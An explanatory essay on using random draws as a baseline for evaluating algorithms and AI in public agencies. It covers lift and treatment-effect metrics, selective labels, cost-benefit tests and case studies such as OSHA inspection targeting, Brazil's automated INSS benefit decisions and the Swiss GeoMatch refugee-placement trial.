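# Random selection as a baseline for judging AI in public decision-making

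## What is drawn by lot, and what a baseline is for

Random selection in government means using a draw with known odds to settle who receives something or who decides something. Courts use it to call jurors, tax offices use it to pick some of their audits, and a few research funders now use it to choose among good proposals. Public agencies also use artificial intelligence (AI) to rank, select and advise, and some people propose letting it make whole decisions. Judging such a system requires a baseline, which is the alternative procedure whose results the system must exceed to justify its use. A random draw is the simplest baseline because it uses no information about the cases.

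A labor inspectorate might oversee 10,000 workplaces and have staff for 1,000 inspections a year. It could let experienced officials pick the sites they suspect, apply a written rule such as inspecting every site whose injury rate passes a threshold, visit the 1,000 sites a statistical model scores highest, or draw sites by lot. This is a common position for a regulator. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lacks the resources to inspect every eligible site under Site-Specific Targeting, its program for workplaces outside construction, according to the *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014). In practice OSHA mixes methods. Its current inspection list includes sites with high or rising injury rates, some sites with low rates, and a random sample of sites that failed to report their injuries, according to *OSHA’s Updated Site-Specific Targeting Inspection Plan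 Just Took Effect*, a guide for employers by the law firm Fisher Phillips.

### Drawing cases, people or outcomes

In a case lottery, a random draw decides which people, firms or applications receive a benefit, a burden or an inspection. *Randomisation as a tool for organisational decision-making* (Dushnitsky, Eggers and colleagues, 2023) describes two research funders that use a draw only after expert review. At the British Academy, experts judge whether each proposal is fundable, and if there isn't enough money for all the fundable ones, they enter a draw with equal chances. At the Swiss National Science Foundation, experts rank all the proposals, and the draw is used only for those near the funding line.

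The inspectorate could instead draw people by lot. It might invite a hundred residents, give them evidence about accidents and the cost of compliance, and ask them which hazards inspectors should prioritize. Choosing decision-makers or advisers from the public at random is called sortition, and a group chosen this way is an allotted body. Examples include juries and citizens' assemblies. A citizens' assembly hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations on a public question, and its organizers try to make it a cross-section of the population.

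A draw can even pick the outcome of a vote. In a random ballot, every voter marks a favorite, an official draws one paper at random, and the option on that paper wins. Hardly anyone proposes this for real elections, but the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, never rewards a voter for misstating a preference, and never picks an option that everyone likes less than some alternative.

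Ancient Athens used sortition, or selection by lot, to fill most of its magistracies, usually for a year at a time, and to draw juries of typically 501 men, though it elected its generals. Florence began in 1328 to draw magistrates from sacks of approved names, and Venice drew the committees that nominated candidates. The political scientist Hubertus Buchstein recounts in *Democracy and lottery* that residents of Genoa bet on the draw for the city council and called the betting a lottery, which gave us the word. He thinks these cities valued the lot largely for avoiding faction and bribery. Modern representative governments used it for little besides juries until the 1970s, when writers such as Robert Dahl took it up again. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, has since counted almost 600 citizens' assemblies and similar bodies.

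### Two meanings of "better than random"

Drawing lots can select either cases or people, so "better than random" can refer to two tests, and a system could pass one and fail the other.

Suppose that 500 of the inspectorate's 10,000 workplaces have a serious violation. That 5 percent is the base rate, the share of all cases that have the feature sought. It is also the expected hit rate of a case lottery, so 1,000 random visits will turn up about 50 violations. If visits to the 1,000 sites with the highest scores turn up 150, the model's lift (the hit rate divided by the base rate) is 3. This clearly shows that its scores help locate violations, but nothing more. The agency might still be looking for the wrong violations, or paying more for the model than the extra 100 are worth.

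Beating an allotted body is a different test, and much harder to define. Chance only decides who the members are. They then read, question witnesses and argue, and Buchstein points out that afterward they no longer simply mirror the public, because their preferences have changed. The AI is therefore being compared with a group of informed people who can weigh one aim against another. An inspectorate faces many such choices, including whether one likely death is worth more visits than forty likely back injuries, and whether remote districts should get some inspections even if inspectors find little there.

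OSHA's records show where such choices enter. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used machine learning to estimate what the agency could have achieved by inspecting different sites. Sending inspectors where a visit would prevent the most injuries could have averted as much as twice as many injuries as its actual inspections did. Sending them where the most injuries were likely to happen would have done nearly as well. Both approaches count serious injuries, a measure someone had to choose before the model could rank sites, and a panel of residents might have chosen a different one. Johnson and Levine (2024) acknowledge part of this in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, an essay for general readers, where they write that agencies must balance such gains against worries about transparency and fairness. A hit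 rate does not determine how to strike that balance, so comparisons with an allotted body must also consider other things, such as the quality of the reasons or whether the people affected accept the result.

### What a random baseline is good for

The most familiar use of a case lottery is to set a minimum standard for accuracy. In some fields that standard is low, but in others trained people barely beat it. Dushnitsky and colleagues review research on expert judgment and conclude that experts beat chance on average, but often by a small margin. In the studies they cite on research proposals, reviewers' scores predicted later performance moderately at best, and in one case not at all. A draw also takes almost no time or money, which Buchstein counts among the main arguments for using one, so a scoring system that is only as accurate as a lottery is the worse choice.

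A lottery also sets a standard of equal treatment. In the inspectorate's draw, every workplace has the same one-in-ten chance of a visit. Under a score, the top 1,000 sites are certain to be visited and the other 9,000 have no chance, and that can stay so year after year. The site ranked 1,001 is not visited, even though its score may be almost the same as that of the site above it. Unequal chances may well be right, since a foundry is more dangerous than a bookshop, but the agency should then justify each departure from equality, and comparison with the lottery shows how large the departure is. Intermediate arrangements are possible, such as a weighted lottery that gives higher chances to those with stronger claims. However, a lottery gives equal chances only to the workplaces on its list. OSHA's targeting program covers workplaces with 20 or more employees, so a fair draw among those would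 do nothing for the staff of a workshop with twelve.

In practice, the zeros can weaken deterrence. Buchstein explains that spot checks in tax, doping and food hygiene give everybody some reason to keep to the rules, because nobody knows whether an inspector will come. An employer that can work out that its score is too low to prompt an inspection has less reason to comply.

Measurement is the use of random selection that gets the least attention outside statistics. An agency that visits only high-scoring sites never learns what it would have found at the others, so it can't tell how good the score is. It can find out with a random holdout, a share of cases that it decides or checks at random to measure performance. OSHA did something close to this in an earlier version of its targeting program, which relied on injury figures submitted by employers. A low figure can mean a safe site or a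 careless report, so OSHA added a random sample of low-rate establishments "to verify data accuracy and quality control", according to an agency memo quoted in Safety+Health's *OSHA revises Site-Specific Targeting Program*.

Random choice can also show whether inspections do any good, not just whether they find violations. Sites picked by the draw differ from those passed over only by luck, so if their injury rates later differ by more than luck would produce, the inspections must be the cause. The *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* describes an earlier California study with this design, published in 2012, which found that random inspections significantly reduced injuries, with no detectable harm to firms' survival, payroll or employment. Johnson and colleagues, working with OSHA's program, estimated that an inspection led to an average of 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years,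 a fall of 9 percent. Without a draw somewhere in the process, estimates like these rely on much weaker comparisons.

### The rivals of the lottery

Few agencies choose most of their cases by lot, so a system that beats a lottery may still be worse than the method it replaces. Johnson and Zhang (2019) make this point in *Manual Categories Versus Machine Learning in U.S. Social Policy* by asking critics of algorithms, "what is the counterfactual?"

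The baseline is often the officials already doing the work. Brazil's federal audit court examined refusals by the national social security institute (INSS) and found faults in 13.20 percent of those that staff issued in 2023, against 10.94 percent of those that software issued between January and May 2024 (Correio da Manhã, 2025). The comparison probably overstates the software's advantage. One purpose of the automation was to leave staff the most complex cases, according to Nicolás and Sampaio (2024) in *Balancing efficiency and public interest*, so staff may have had harder files. The periods also differ, and the figures leave out claims that either side wrongly granted. INSS could have made a much cleaner comparison by assigning a few thousand comparable claims to staff or software by lot.

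A simple rule, such as "visit the sites with the highest injury rates," is another alternative to a model, and it can be hard to beat. It costs little, and an employer can check it. A model that outperforms chance but not this rule adds expense and obscurity for no benefit. But rules can be unfair too. Johnson and Zhang studied how US housing authorities order their waiting lists for rent vouchers and found that they tend to put veterans ahead of households that spend over 30 percent of their income on rent, although helping those households is arguably closer to the purpose of the scheme. It is easy to see which groups the rule favors but much harder to see why. Strict proof requirements then shut out people who qualify but lack the time or know-how to show it. This is good evidence against treating rules as neutral, but weaker evidence for algorithms, which Johnson and Zhang say only "may"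 do better.

Elected politicians become the relevant baseline when a proposal concerns the aims themselves or the power to make law. Buchstein lists four classical arguments for parliaments: elections pick out able people, politics needs specialists, small chambers deliberate better than crowds, and a varied membership protects minorities. He thinks experience has weakened all four but made none of them obsolete. Advocates of lottocracy, in which bodies chosen by lot replace elected legislatures, still have to show that these bodies would do better than parliaments, and anyone who wants to give the same powers to an AI system has to show that it would too.

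### Decision support and delegated governance

The right comparison also depends on how much of the decision the AI makes. In decision support, the system scores or recommends, and an official makes the final decision. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI this way for veterans' claims. Its officials said in July 2026 that AI would not replace human claims processors (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*), while Nikki Budzinski, a member of Congress, said that some employees had reported claims technology producing incorrect information. The fair test of such a tool compares officials who have it with officials who do not, because a wrong suggestion does harm only if it misleads or delays the person reading it.

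Official titles are a poor guide to which arrangement a government has. Albania made an AI system called Diella a "minister" in 2025. But Prime Minister Edi Rama describes technology that supports every step while people still make the decisions in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government account of the country's new procurement model from the Media and Information Agency. Work on building that system had not yet begun.

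In delegated governance, the AI system's output is itself the public decision. INSS is the clearest large example. Its software grants or refuses many claims for pensions, maternity pay and other benefits without an official reviewing them first. According to Nicolás and Sampaio, the share of claims it analyzed automatically rose from 17 percent in 2022 to 36 percent in 2023, and INSS aimed for 55 percent by the end of 2025. It is unclear how much of this is AI in any strong sense, and a good part of it may be ordinary coded rules. Dataprev, the state company that builds the software, unveiled a machine-learning system called Isaac in 2019, but Nicolás and Sampaio found that neither Dataprev nor INSS mentions it any longer.

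An audit found that software had refused 280,231 of 543,419 benefit claims, according to Andrade (2026) in *Maioria das aposentadorias já é negada de forma automática*. The audit court gave Brazil's social security institute (INSS) and its partners 180 days to change the model. Automation had also only partly shortened queues, a main reason for adopting it, according to Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026). In September 2026, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice allowed benefits to be granted by "robots", the term Jornal de Brasília used in *STJ limita atrasados do INSS na Justiça e libera concessão de benefício* (2026). The refusal rate of just over half cannot show by itself that the software decides badly, because that depends on how many of the refused claims were valid and what staff would have done with the same files.

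One arrangement can also turn into the other without anyone deciding that it should. Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer has the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He was talking about software agents on the department's networks, not case decisions, but an office that must read every recommendation on a benefit claim also needs enough staff to do it. If its officials almost never overrule the system, the recommendations may be very good, or nobody may be reading them. Having a second official decide a random sample of the files without seeing the recommendations would help to tell which.

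## How to measure what an algorithm adds to a lottery

A benefits office pays 10,000 claims a year and has enough staff to recheck 1,000 of them. One claim in ten contains an overpayment, so the base rate is 10 percent. If the office picks its 1,000 claims by lot, it should find about 100 overpayments. If it instead rechecks the 1,000 claims that a scoring system ranks highest and finds 150 overpayments, its hit rate (the share of checks that find something) is 15 percent, and its lift (the hit rate divided by the base rate) is 1.5.

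A vendor could truthfully advertise this as 50 percent better than chance. But a perfect ranking would put all 1,000 overpayments at the top of the list, for a lift of 10. The system therefore achieves (1.5 − 1)/(10 − 1), or about 6 percent, of the possible gain over a lottery.

| How the office picks 1,000 claims | Overpayments found | Correct claims rechecked | Lift | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
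| Random draw | 100 | 900 | 1 | 0% |
| Scoring system | 150 | 850 | 1.5 | 6% |
| Perfect ranking | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

Lift is hard to compare across agencies because its maximum varies. That maximum is 1 divided by the base rate or 1 divided by the share of cases checked, whichever is smaller. If the office could recheck 5,000 claims, even a perfect ranking would have a lift of only 2. A lift of 1.5 would then achieve half of the possible gain over random selection.

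The same effect appears in real data. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) trained a model on German labor records to predict how long new jobseekers would stay out of work. About 15 percent of spells lasted more than a year. Screening the 10 percent of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells caught 28 percent of these long spells, and screening 25 percent caught 56 percent. On average, a lottery catches the same share of long spells as the share of jobseekers it screens, so the lifts are 2.8 and about 2.2. The lift fell as screening widened, but the share of the possible gain over a lottery rose from roughly 32 to 41 percent.

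Technical reports more often show a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It plots the share of true cases that a system catches against the share of clean cases it wrongly selects, as the cutoff moves. A lottery that checks 10 percent of claims selects 10 percent of both kinds, so lotteries of different sizes trace the diagonal of the chart. The benefits office's system selects 15 percent of the overpayments and 9.4 percent of the correct claims, which puts it only a little above that line. Reports often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is 0.5 for a lottery and 1 for a perfect ranking. That area averages over cutoffs that would require more checks than the office could ever staff, so the lift at 1,000 checks is more useful to the office.

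### Who bears the wrong checks

The draw sends 900 people with correct claims through a pointless check, and the scoring system sends 850. The totals are close, but the scoring system can burden the same people repeatedly. If its scores depend on things that rarely change, such as household type, it can pick much the same 850 people every year. Under the draw, a given person with a correct claim has a one in a thousand chance of being picked three years running.

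Wrong checks can also concentrate on one group. Suppose that 3,000 of the 9,000 honest claimants have irregular earnings, that the score treats irregular earnings as a warning sign, and that 600 of the 850 wrong checks therefore fall on them. Their chance of a wrong check is 20 percent, against about 4 percent for everyone else. The lift is still 1.5, so an agency that reports only lift would miss this difference.

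### High risk and high benefit

Finding an overpayment is useful because the office can recover the money. Many programs instead select people to change what happens to them next, and a good risk score may not help with that. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin gave its schools dropout risk scores for pupils. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no guidelines on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response. The records therefore can't show whether the scores, however accurate, helped anyone graduate.

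The quantity that matters here is the effect of acting, meaning the difference between a person's outcome with help and without it. Write D for selection (1 if the agency acts on a case and 0 if it does not), τ for the effect of acting on that case, and u for the share of cases selected. The gain over a lottery, per case selected, is

mean effect among those selected − mean effect among all = Cov(D, τ)/u

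The second term on the left is there because a lottery's picks benefit, on average, as much as the whole population would. By definition, Cov(D, τ) is the mean of D × τ minus the product of their means. The mean of D is u, and the mean of D × τ is u times the mean effect among those selected, so dividing the covariance by u gives the left-hand side.

If a city can send a caseworker to only one of four households, and a visit would prevent 8, 4, 0 and 0 missed rent payments respectively, a random draw prevents 3 on average. A score that picks the first household prevents 5 more than the draw. A score that picks a household the visit would not help prevents 3 fewer, even if that household is the most likely of the four to lose its home. So a system can have a high lift for finding people in trouble and still do worse than a lottery at helping them. In the benefits office, the two measures agree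 because the effect of a check is 1 for an overpayment and 0 for a correct claim. The formula then gives the hit rate minus the base rate, or 5 extra overpayments found per 100 checks.

Choosing people by risk can miss those who would benefit most, as a trial at the City University of New York shows. In 2017 the university and the nonprofit ideas42 sent reminders about renewing financial aid to a random half of 25,167 students, which raised on-time filing by 6.4 percentage points, from 37 percent. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) used the results to compare ways of choosing which half to remind. Reminding a random half would secure half of the gain from reminding everyone. Reminding the half with the highest predicted effect would have secured about 68 percent of it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 77. Using a risk score to remind the students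 least likely to file did very poorly, because reminders worked better on students who already had a fair chance of filing.

At OSHA, by contrast, ranking by risk would have done almost as well as ranking by benefit. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) compares random selection, targeting by risk and targeting by predicted benefit, using data from five randomized trials of programs ranging from grants for very poor families in India to acupuncture for headaches. Targeting by risk tended to beat random selection, but the confidence intervals overlapped in all five trials. Targeting by predicted benefit was significantly better than targeting by risk only in a Tennessee trial of small school classes. When the researchers gave the model part of the outcome data in advance, to simulate having much better data, targeting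 by predicted benefit did best in every trial. Ranking by predicted benefit therefore looks like the right approach, but most agencies probably lack the data to do it.

*Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extends the comparison with a lottery to a family of scores for whole rankings. The scores use the same difference in means, calculated for each share of cases an agency might select. If the city ranks its four households correctly, the gain over a draw is 5 per visit when it makes one visit, 3 when it makes two, 1 when it makes three, and 0 when it visits everyone. A rank-weighted average treatment effect (RATE) is a weighted average of these gains. Equal weights give a measure called AUTOC, which is 2.25 here.

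The Qini curve, which comes from marketing, plots the cumulative gain from following a ranking as the share of people treated grows. The Qini coefficient is the area between this curve and the line for random selection. It is another RATE, with each difference weighted by the share treated, and here it is 0.875.

The choice of weights matters when a ranking has errors near the top. If the city swaps its first two households, AUTOC falls by 44 percent and the Qini coefficient by 29 percent. AUTOC therefore suits a program that can reach only a few people, and Qini suits one that will reach many. An agency that will check exactly 10 percent of cases needs neither, because it can use the difference at 10 percent. A lottery scores zero on average on all these measures. When Yadlowsky and his co-authors applied them to two large trials of blood pressure treatment, they found no significant evidence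 that some patients benefited more than others. If the effects are that uniform, no ranking of those patients would do better than a lottery.

### Cases that nobody checked

All these calculations lack outcomes for the cases an agency passed over, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would have misbehaved before trial only if it releases the defendant. The problem also occurs in child welfare, policing and financial auditing, according to the literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024). *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such records learns to pick out the real cases among those a human already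 suspected, rather than among all cases.

It also makes lift easy to miscalculate. Suppose that before buying its system, the benefits office rechecked 1,000 claims that looked odd to its staff and found 120 overpayments. If it counts every unchecked claim as correct, it gets a base rate of 1.2 percent and calculates a lift of 12.5 for the new system. If it uses the staff's hit rate as the base rate, it gets a lift of 1.25. The true lift is 1.5, but the office can't work that out from its files, because they show only that between 120 and 9,120 claims contain an overpayment.

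Liu and colleagues offer two approaches. One is to work with ranges like this and see which conclusions hold across the whole range. The other is to assume that, among cases with the same recorded features, those that officials checked do not differ from those they skipped. This gives precise answers, but it is a strong assumption when officials act on unrecorded hunches.

A random holdout makes the assumption true by design. The office draws 500 claims at random from all 10,000 and rechecks every one, whatever its score. If 50 contain overpayments, the estimated base rate is 10 percent, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/500), or 1.3 percentage points. The 95 percent interval runs from about 7.4 to 12.6 percent. If we also allow for chance in the system's own hit rate, its lift could be from about 1.1 to 2.0. That is enough to show that the system beats a lottery, but not by how much.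 Halving the standard error would take a holdout of 2,000. If the 500 checks come out of the usual 1,000, the office misses at most about 25 overpayments that year that it would otherwise have found, which seems a small loss for learning whether the system works.

### Helping people and learning at the same time

An agency can measure the base rate by checking a random sample of cases. To measure the effect of help, it must withhold help from some people at random, and many officials understandably refuse to do that to those in greatest need.

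*Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (Wilder and Welle, 2025) proposes a compromise, a lottery weighted by need in which nobody's chance of help reaches 0 or 1. In the simplest version of the method, giving someone a chance p adds variance to the estimated effect in proportion to 1/p + 1/(1 − p). This is 4 at a chance of 50 percent, about 11 at 90 percent and 101 at 99 percent. Cutting a needy person's chance from 99 to 90 percent therefore removes almost nine-tenths of the variance they add, while barely changing who gets help.

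One test of the idea used records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, covering 9,213 people eligible for housing assistance and 76,052 people released from jail. The rules tested could keep 90 percent of the best possible targeting and still measure a program's average effect, with about 1.5 to 3 times as many people as a standard randomized trial needs. Under strict targeting, the county could only compare people just above and just below the cutoff, which needed 4 to 10 times as many people and measures the effect only near the cutoff. The program effects were simulated, mostly as a 10 percent cut in bad outcomes. Other simulated effects gave similar results, though a live program could still differ.

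### Ranking neighborhoods instead of people

An agency can sometimes beat a lottery without scoring anyone. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) compares targeting help by individual prediction with sending it to the worst-off neighborhoods, schools or hospitals. In the paper's basic model, help raises a person's welfare by a fixed amount up to a maximum, so help for the well-off is partly wasted. Individual predictions cost money from the same budget, while statistics about each neighborhood are free. The model also assumes that local administrators can mostly avoid helping their best-off residents. Under these assumptions, choosing by neighborhood does at least as well as individual prediction when inequality between neighborhoods is high or the budget is small, unless prediction is almost free.

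In the simplest version, everyone in the chosen neighborhoods gets help. As a fraction of the best possible result, each dollar then achieves at least

(1 − ρ) + gρ(1 − B/C)

Here ρ is the share of people too well-off to benefit fully, g measures how widely neighborhoods differ in that share, and B/C is the budget divided by the cost of helping everyone. The first term is what random targeting achieves, and the second is the gain from inequality. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the budget covers 10 percent of people. A lottery achieves 0.50. With large differences between neighborhoods (g = 0.8), the neighborhood method achieves at least 0.86, so even perfect individual predictions can outperform it only if they cost less than 14 percent of the budget. With small differences (g = 0.2), the guaranteed minimum drops to 0.59, and predictions could cost up to 41 percent of the budget and still outperform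 the neighborhood method.

Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025), in *Who Pays the RENT?*, dispute two of these assumptions. They studied canvassers in St. Louis who go door to door to tell tenants at risk of eviction where to get help. Much of the cost of this outreach is travel, which the model leaves out, and canvassers who cover a whole neighborhood knock on every door because they don't know which residents are doing well. One scenario assumed a budget large enough to visit every property in three neighborhoods of St. Louis County, and a 30 percent reduction in the chance of eviction from each visit. Visiting only high-risk properties would avert an expected 67 evictions, compared with 12 for canvassing whole neighborhoods. The advantage faded only when the budget was low, travel between neighborhoods was extremely expensive, and canvassers had to visit the riskiest properties first.

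St. Louis is one of the most segregated cities in the United States, yet its high-risk buildings were spread widely. Even severe inequality may therefore not be enough for targeting neighborhoods to work better than targeting individuals. But *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026), which extended the original model to include privacy protection and an explicit lottery, again found that targeting neighborhoods works better when budgets are small, data is expensive, inequality is high and individuals are hard to predict. An agency can settle much of this by finding out how tightly need is clustered and what each extra visit or prediction would cost.

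### When a system pays for itself

A system's cost and the harm of its mistakes can outweigh its extra finds. Let m be the number of checks, b the base rate, L the lift, v the value of each find, and F the yearly cost of the system, including finds forgone for the holdout. Let h be the harm of one wrong check, which may differ between the two methods. The system beats the lottery when

m × b × (L − 1) × v > F + m × (1 − bL) × h(system) − m × (1 − b) × h(lottery)

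The left side is the value of the extra finds, and the right side is the cost of the system plus any added harm. For a program meant to help people, the left side becomes m times the gain in mean effect, valued in money.

Suppose the benefits office values each overpayment found at $1,000, pays $40,000 a year for its system, and counts a wrong check as $20 of a claimant's time under either method. The left side is $50,000 and the right side is $39,000, so the system passes, as it would with any lift above about 1.39. But a wrong check may do more harm under the system, because staff may suspend payments to a claimant with a high score, whereas being picked in a random draw implies no suspicion. If that harm rises to $35 per wrong check, the right side becomes $51,750 and the system fails.

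The office should also compare the algorithm with other uses of the money. In the German data, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found that screening more jobseekers generally identified more of the long-term unemployed than a comparable improvement in prediction did. They also found that a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper identified only 1 to 8 percent fewer than their full model. They assume that wrongly selecting someone does no harm, which is more reasonable for offering job counseling than for checking for fraud.

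The benefits office can include that harm by counting each wrong check as a $20 cost. If a recheck costs $50, the $40,000 spent on the system would pay for 800 more random checks. Those would find about 80 more overpayments, compared with 50 for the system. With wrong checks included, the larger lottery is worth $65,600 and the system $51,000. The system would need a lift of about 1.64 to match the larger lottery.

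## Algorithms tested against random selection in public agencies

One of the cleanest tests of an algorithm against a lottery took place in the Swiss asylum system. Switzerland spreads refugees across its 26 cantons, and few move to another within three years, partly because the law restricts it, so the first placement can affect their job prospects for a long time. Between January 2020 and June 2023, the State Secretariat for Migration (SEM) randomly split about 2,000 cases, each a family or a single person, into two groups. GeoMatch, a machine-learning tool, recommended a canton for each case in one group, and a random draw picked the canton in the other. The results appear in Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026), *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*.

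GeoMatch predicts what share of the next three years each adult would spend employed if placed in each canton. It uses only their age, gender, marital status, family size, nationality, native language and date of arrival. It averages the predictions for the adults in a case, then searches for the placements that would give the highest total employment, while saving scarce places for later arrivals who may fit them better.

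GeoMatch and the random draw had separate but identical quotas, which fixed how many refugees each canton took and balanced the main nationalities across cantons. GeoMatch therefore could not raise employment by sending more refugees to the cantons with the most jobs, only by matching individuals to cantons that suited them. Placement officers made the final decision. They saw every recommendation in the same format, and neither they nor the refugees knew whether it came from GeoMatch or the draw.

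The draw also resembled normal practice. SEM usually uses quotas to place refugees who have no legal tie to a canton, working from its records and without considering where they are likely to find a job. So by comparing the algorithm with a lottery, the trial also compared it with something close to the existing procedure, which is rare.

### What the Swiss trial found

In the control group, adults worked in 22.3 percent of the months in their first three years. GeoMatch's recommendations raised this by 2.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 4.33), or about 0.8 months of work, a relative gain of about 10 percent. The interval barely excludes zero, so the algorithm probably beat the lottery, but the gain could be anywhere from trivial to substantial.

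The gain was larger for later arrivals. Among cases placed in 2022 and 2023 it was 3.9 points (1.1 to 6.7), or about 17 percent, while the 2020 and 2021 groups showed no clear effect. Bansak and colleagues attribute the difference to the pandemic. GeoMatch was trained on data from earlier years, and many refugees' first jobs are in restaurants and hotels, which closed or stopped hiring. In those years, the cantons it ranked highest for a person were little better than those it ranked somewhat lower. The explanation is plausible, and the team had warned of the problem in its advance plan for the analysis. But the team did not specify this split in the plan, and the difference between the two periods is statistically significant only after adjusting for the refugees' characteristics.

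The effect also grew with time. Three years after placement, 47.7 percent of control cases had at least one adult in work, and GeoMatch's recommendations raised that share by 5.2 percentage points (1.1 to 9.2). This measure was not in the advance plan either. For individual adults the gain was 4.6 points, close to what studies in Denmark and Germany found for several hundred hours of language classes. The gain seems to have come more from steadier work than from more people finding work. The share of cases in which someone held a job for six months rose by 5.6 points, but the share in which anyone had worked at some point did not clearly change.

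Bansak and his co-authors consider this a conservative test. The Swiss register does not record education, occupation, work history or language skills, all of which help predict employment. The quotas ruled out many promising matches, and because each group had its own quotas, GeoMatch could optimize over only about half the places. SEM also kept the original method throughout, although better ones had become available. Better data would probably help. Looser quotas might too, but they would make the distribution less even, which the quotas exist to prevent and the Swiss government may not want.

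The team assumes the tool costs 50 Swiss francs per adult to run and values each extra month of employment at 1,950 francs in lower support payments and higher taxes and contributions. That gives a return of about 27 francs per franc spent, excluding the cost of developing the tool. But this ratio is as uncertain as the main result, and at the bottom of the confidence interval the public would gain about 35 francs per adult, less than the running cost.

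The evaluators also developed GeoMatch, which is a reason for some caution. However, they registered their main analysis before receiving the employment data, which came from government records that neither they nor the placement officers could influence.

### Why the earlier estimates were so much higher

In 2018, the same research group had published far larger estimates in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*. Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues used backtests, which apply a new method to old records to estimate what it would have achieved. For 919 refugees who arrived in the United States in the summer of 2016, the share in work after 90 days would have risen from 34 to 48 percent, a gain of about 41 percent. For 888 refugees who arrived in Switzerland in 2013, the share in work in their third year would have risen from 15 to 26 percent, a gain of about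 73 percent. The researchers warned that nobody had tried the algorithm on new arrivals and called for a randomized trial.

The gains in the Swiss backtest and the trial should be compared in percentage points, because relative increases exaggerate the gap between them. The backtest projected a gain of 11 points. The closest figure from the trial is 4.6 points, for individual adults after three years, which is a little under half the projected gain. By then, 44.8 percent of adults in the trial's control group were in work, against 15 percent in the backtest, so even an 11-point gain in the trial would have been a relative increase of only about 25 percent.

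Part of the shortfall comes from restrictions that the backtest did not include. It had no nationality quotas, so it could send French-speaking refugees to French-speaking cantons. Earlier Swiss research found that placing refugees on the side of the French–German language border that matched their language more than doubled employment over five years. The backtest also used more information about each refugee and could assign a whole year's arrivals at once, while SEM had to place each case before knowing who would come next.

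The method of evaluation may also have inflated the estimates. No one could observe how refugees would have done in cantons they never went to, so the 2018 paper relied on the model's own predictions. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, argue that this can show large gains where none exist. Suppose a refugee has a 20 percent chance of finding work in each of three cantons, but a model estimates 16, 20 and 24 percent. The algorithm picks the third canton, and an evaluation based on the same estimates puts the refugee's chance there at 24 percent. The result is an apparent 20 percent improvement over a random draw, although the choice of canton made no difference.

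To see how large this error could get, Bastani and colleagues built artificial data that closely resembled the refugee records, but in which no placement method could do better than random assignment. The 2018 method still estimated gains of around 60 percent. Training one model to choose and a second to evaluate does not reliably solve the problem, because both can make the same kinds of mistakes. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science*, and 53 of them used the method.

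The refugee researchers responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). They reanalyzed the US records, looking only at refugees whom the resettlement agency had happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them. This method doesn't rely on predictions, but it works only because the agency's original placements were close to random. With the 2018 model, it gave an estimated gain of 14 points, compared with 13 from the original method. With newer models and all of the 2016 placements, it gave 4 points, compared with 8 from the original method.

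Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive their original results. That conclusion seems too confident. The first interval runs from about 0 to 29 points and the second from −7 to 16. Intervals this wide fit a gain half as large just as well as the one they reported, although several of their other estimates are more precise and clearly above zero.

The trial is better evidence on this point. For the 2022 and 2023 arrivals, the version of GeoMatch that SEM used predicted a gain of 3.0 points, and the measured gain was 3.9. Since the predictions were not inflated once they included the quotas and the limited data, most of the shortfall probably came from the restrictions, although the measured gain is too uncertain to rule out some inflation in the 2018 figures. Either way, an agency considering a similar system should not base its budget on a backtest.

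### A good hit rate with small savings

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) regularly compares one of its models with random selection. People who apply for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. Since 2021, a machine-learning model has scored these requests for fraud risk. Staff review the requests it rates as risky, along with a random sample of those it rates as low risk, and decide whether to pay. They do not see the scores or know which requests the model selected. According to DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the model was 2.9 times as effective as a stratified random sample at identifying fraudulent requests in 2024–25.

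DWP built that sample by combining random samples of low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If this meant half of each, the model could hardly score above 2, because the high-risk half alone would give the sample half of the model's hit rate. So DWP must have sampled both kinds of request at the same rate or adjusted the results afterward. Either way, 2.9 would be a real improvement over random selection, but DWP should explain how it calculated the figure.

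DWP counts a request as fraudulent when an official refuses to pay it. Hiding the model's scores from officials prevents them from simply agreeing with it, which makes this a much better test than most. But the test can't detect errors that officials and the model share. If the model flags a claim because of a harmless pattern and an official refuses it for the same reason, the refusal will count as a success for the model.

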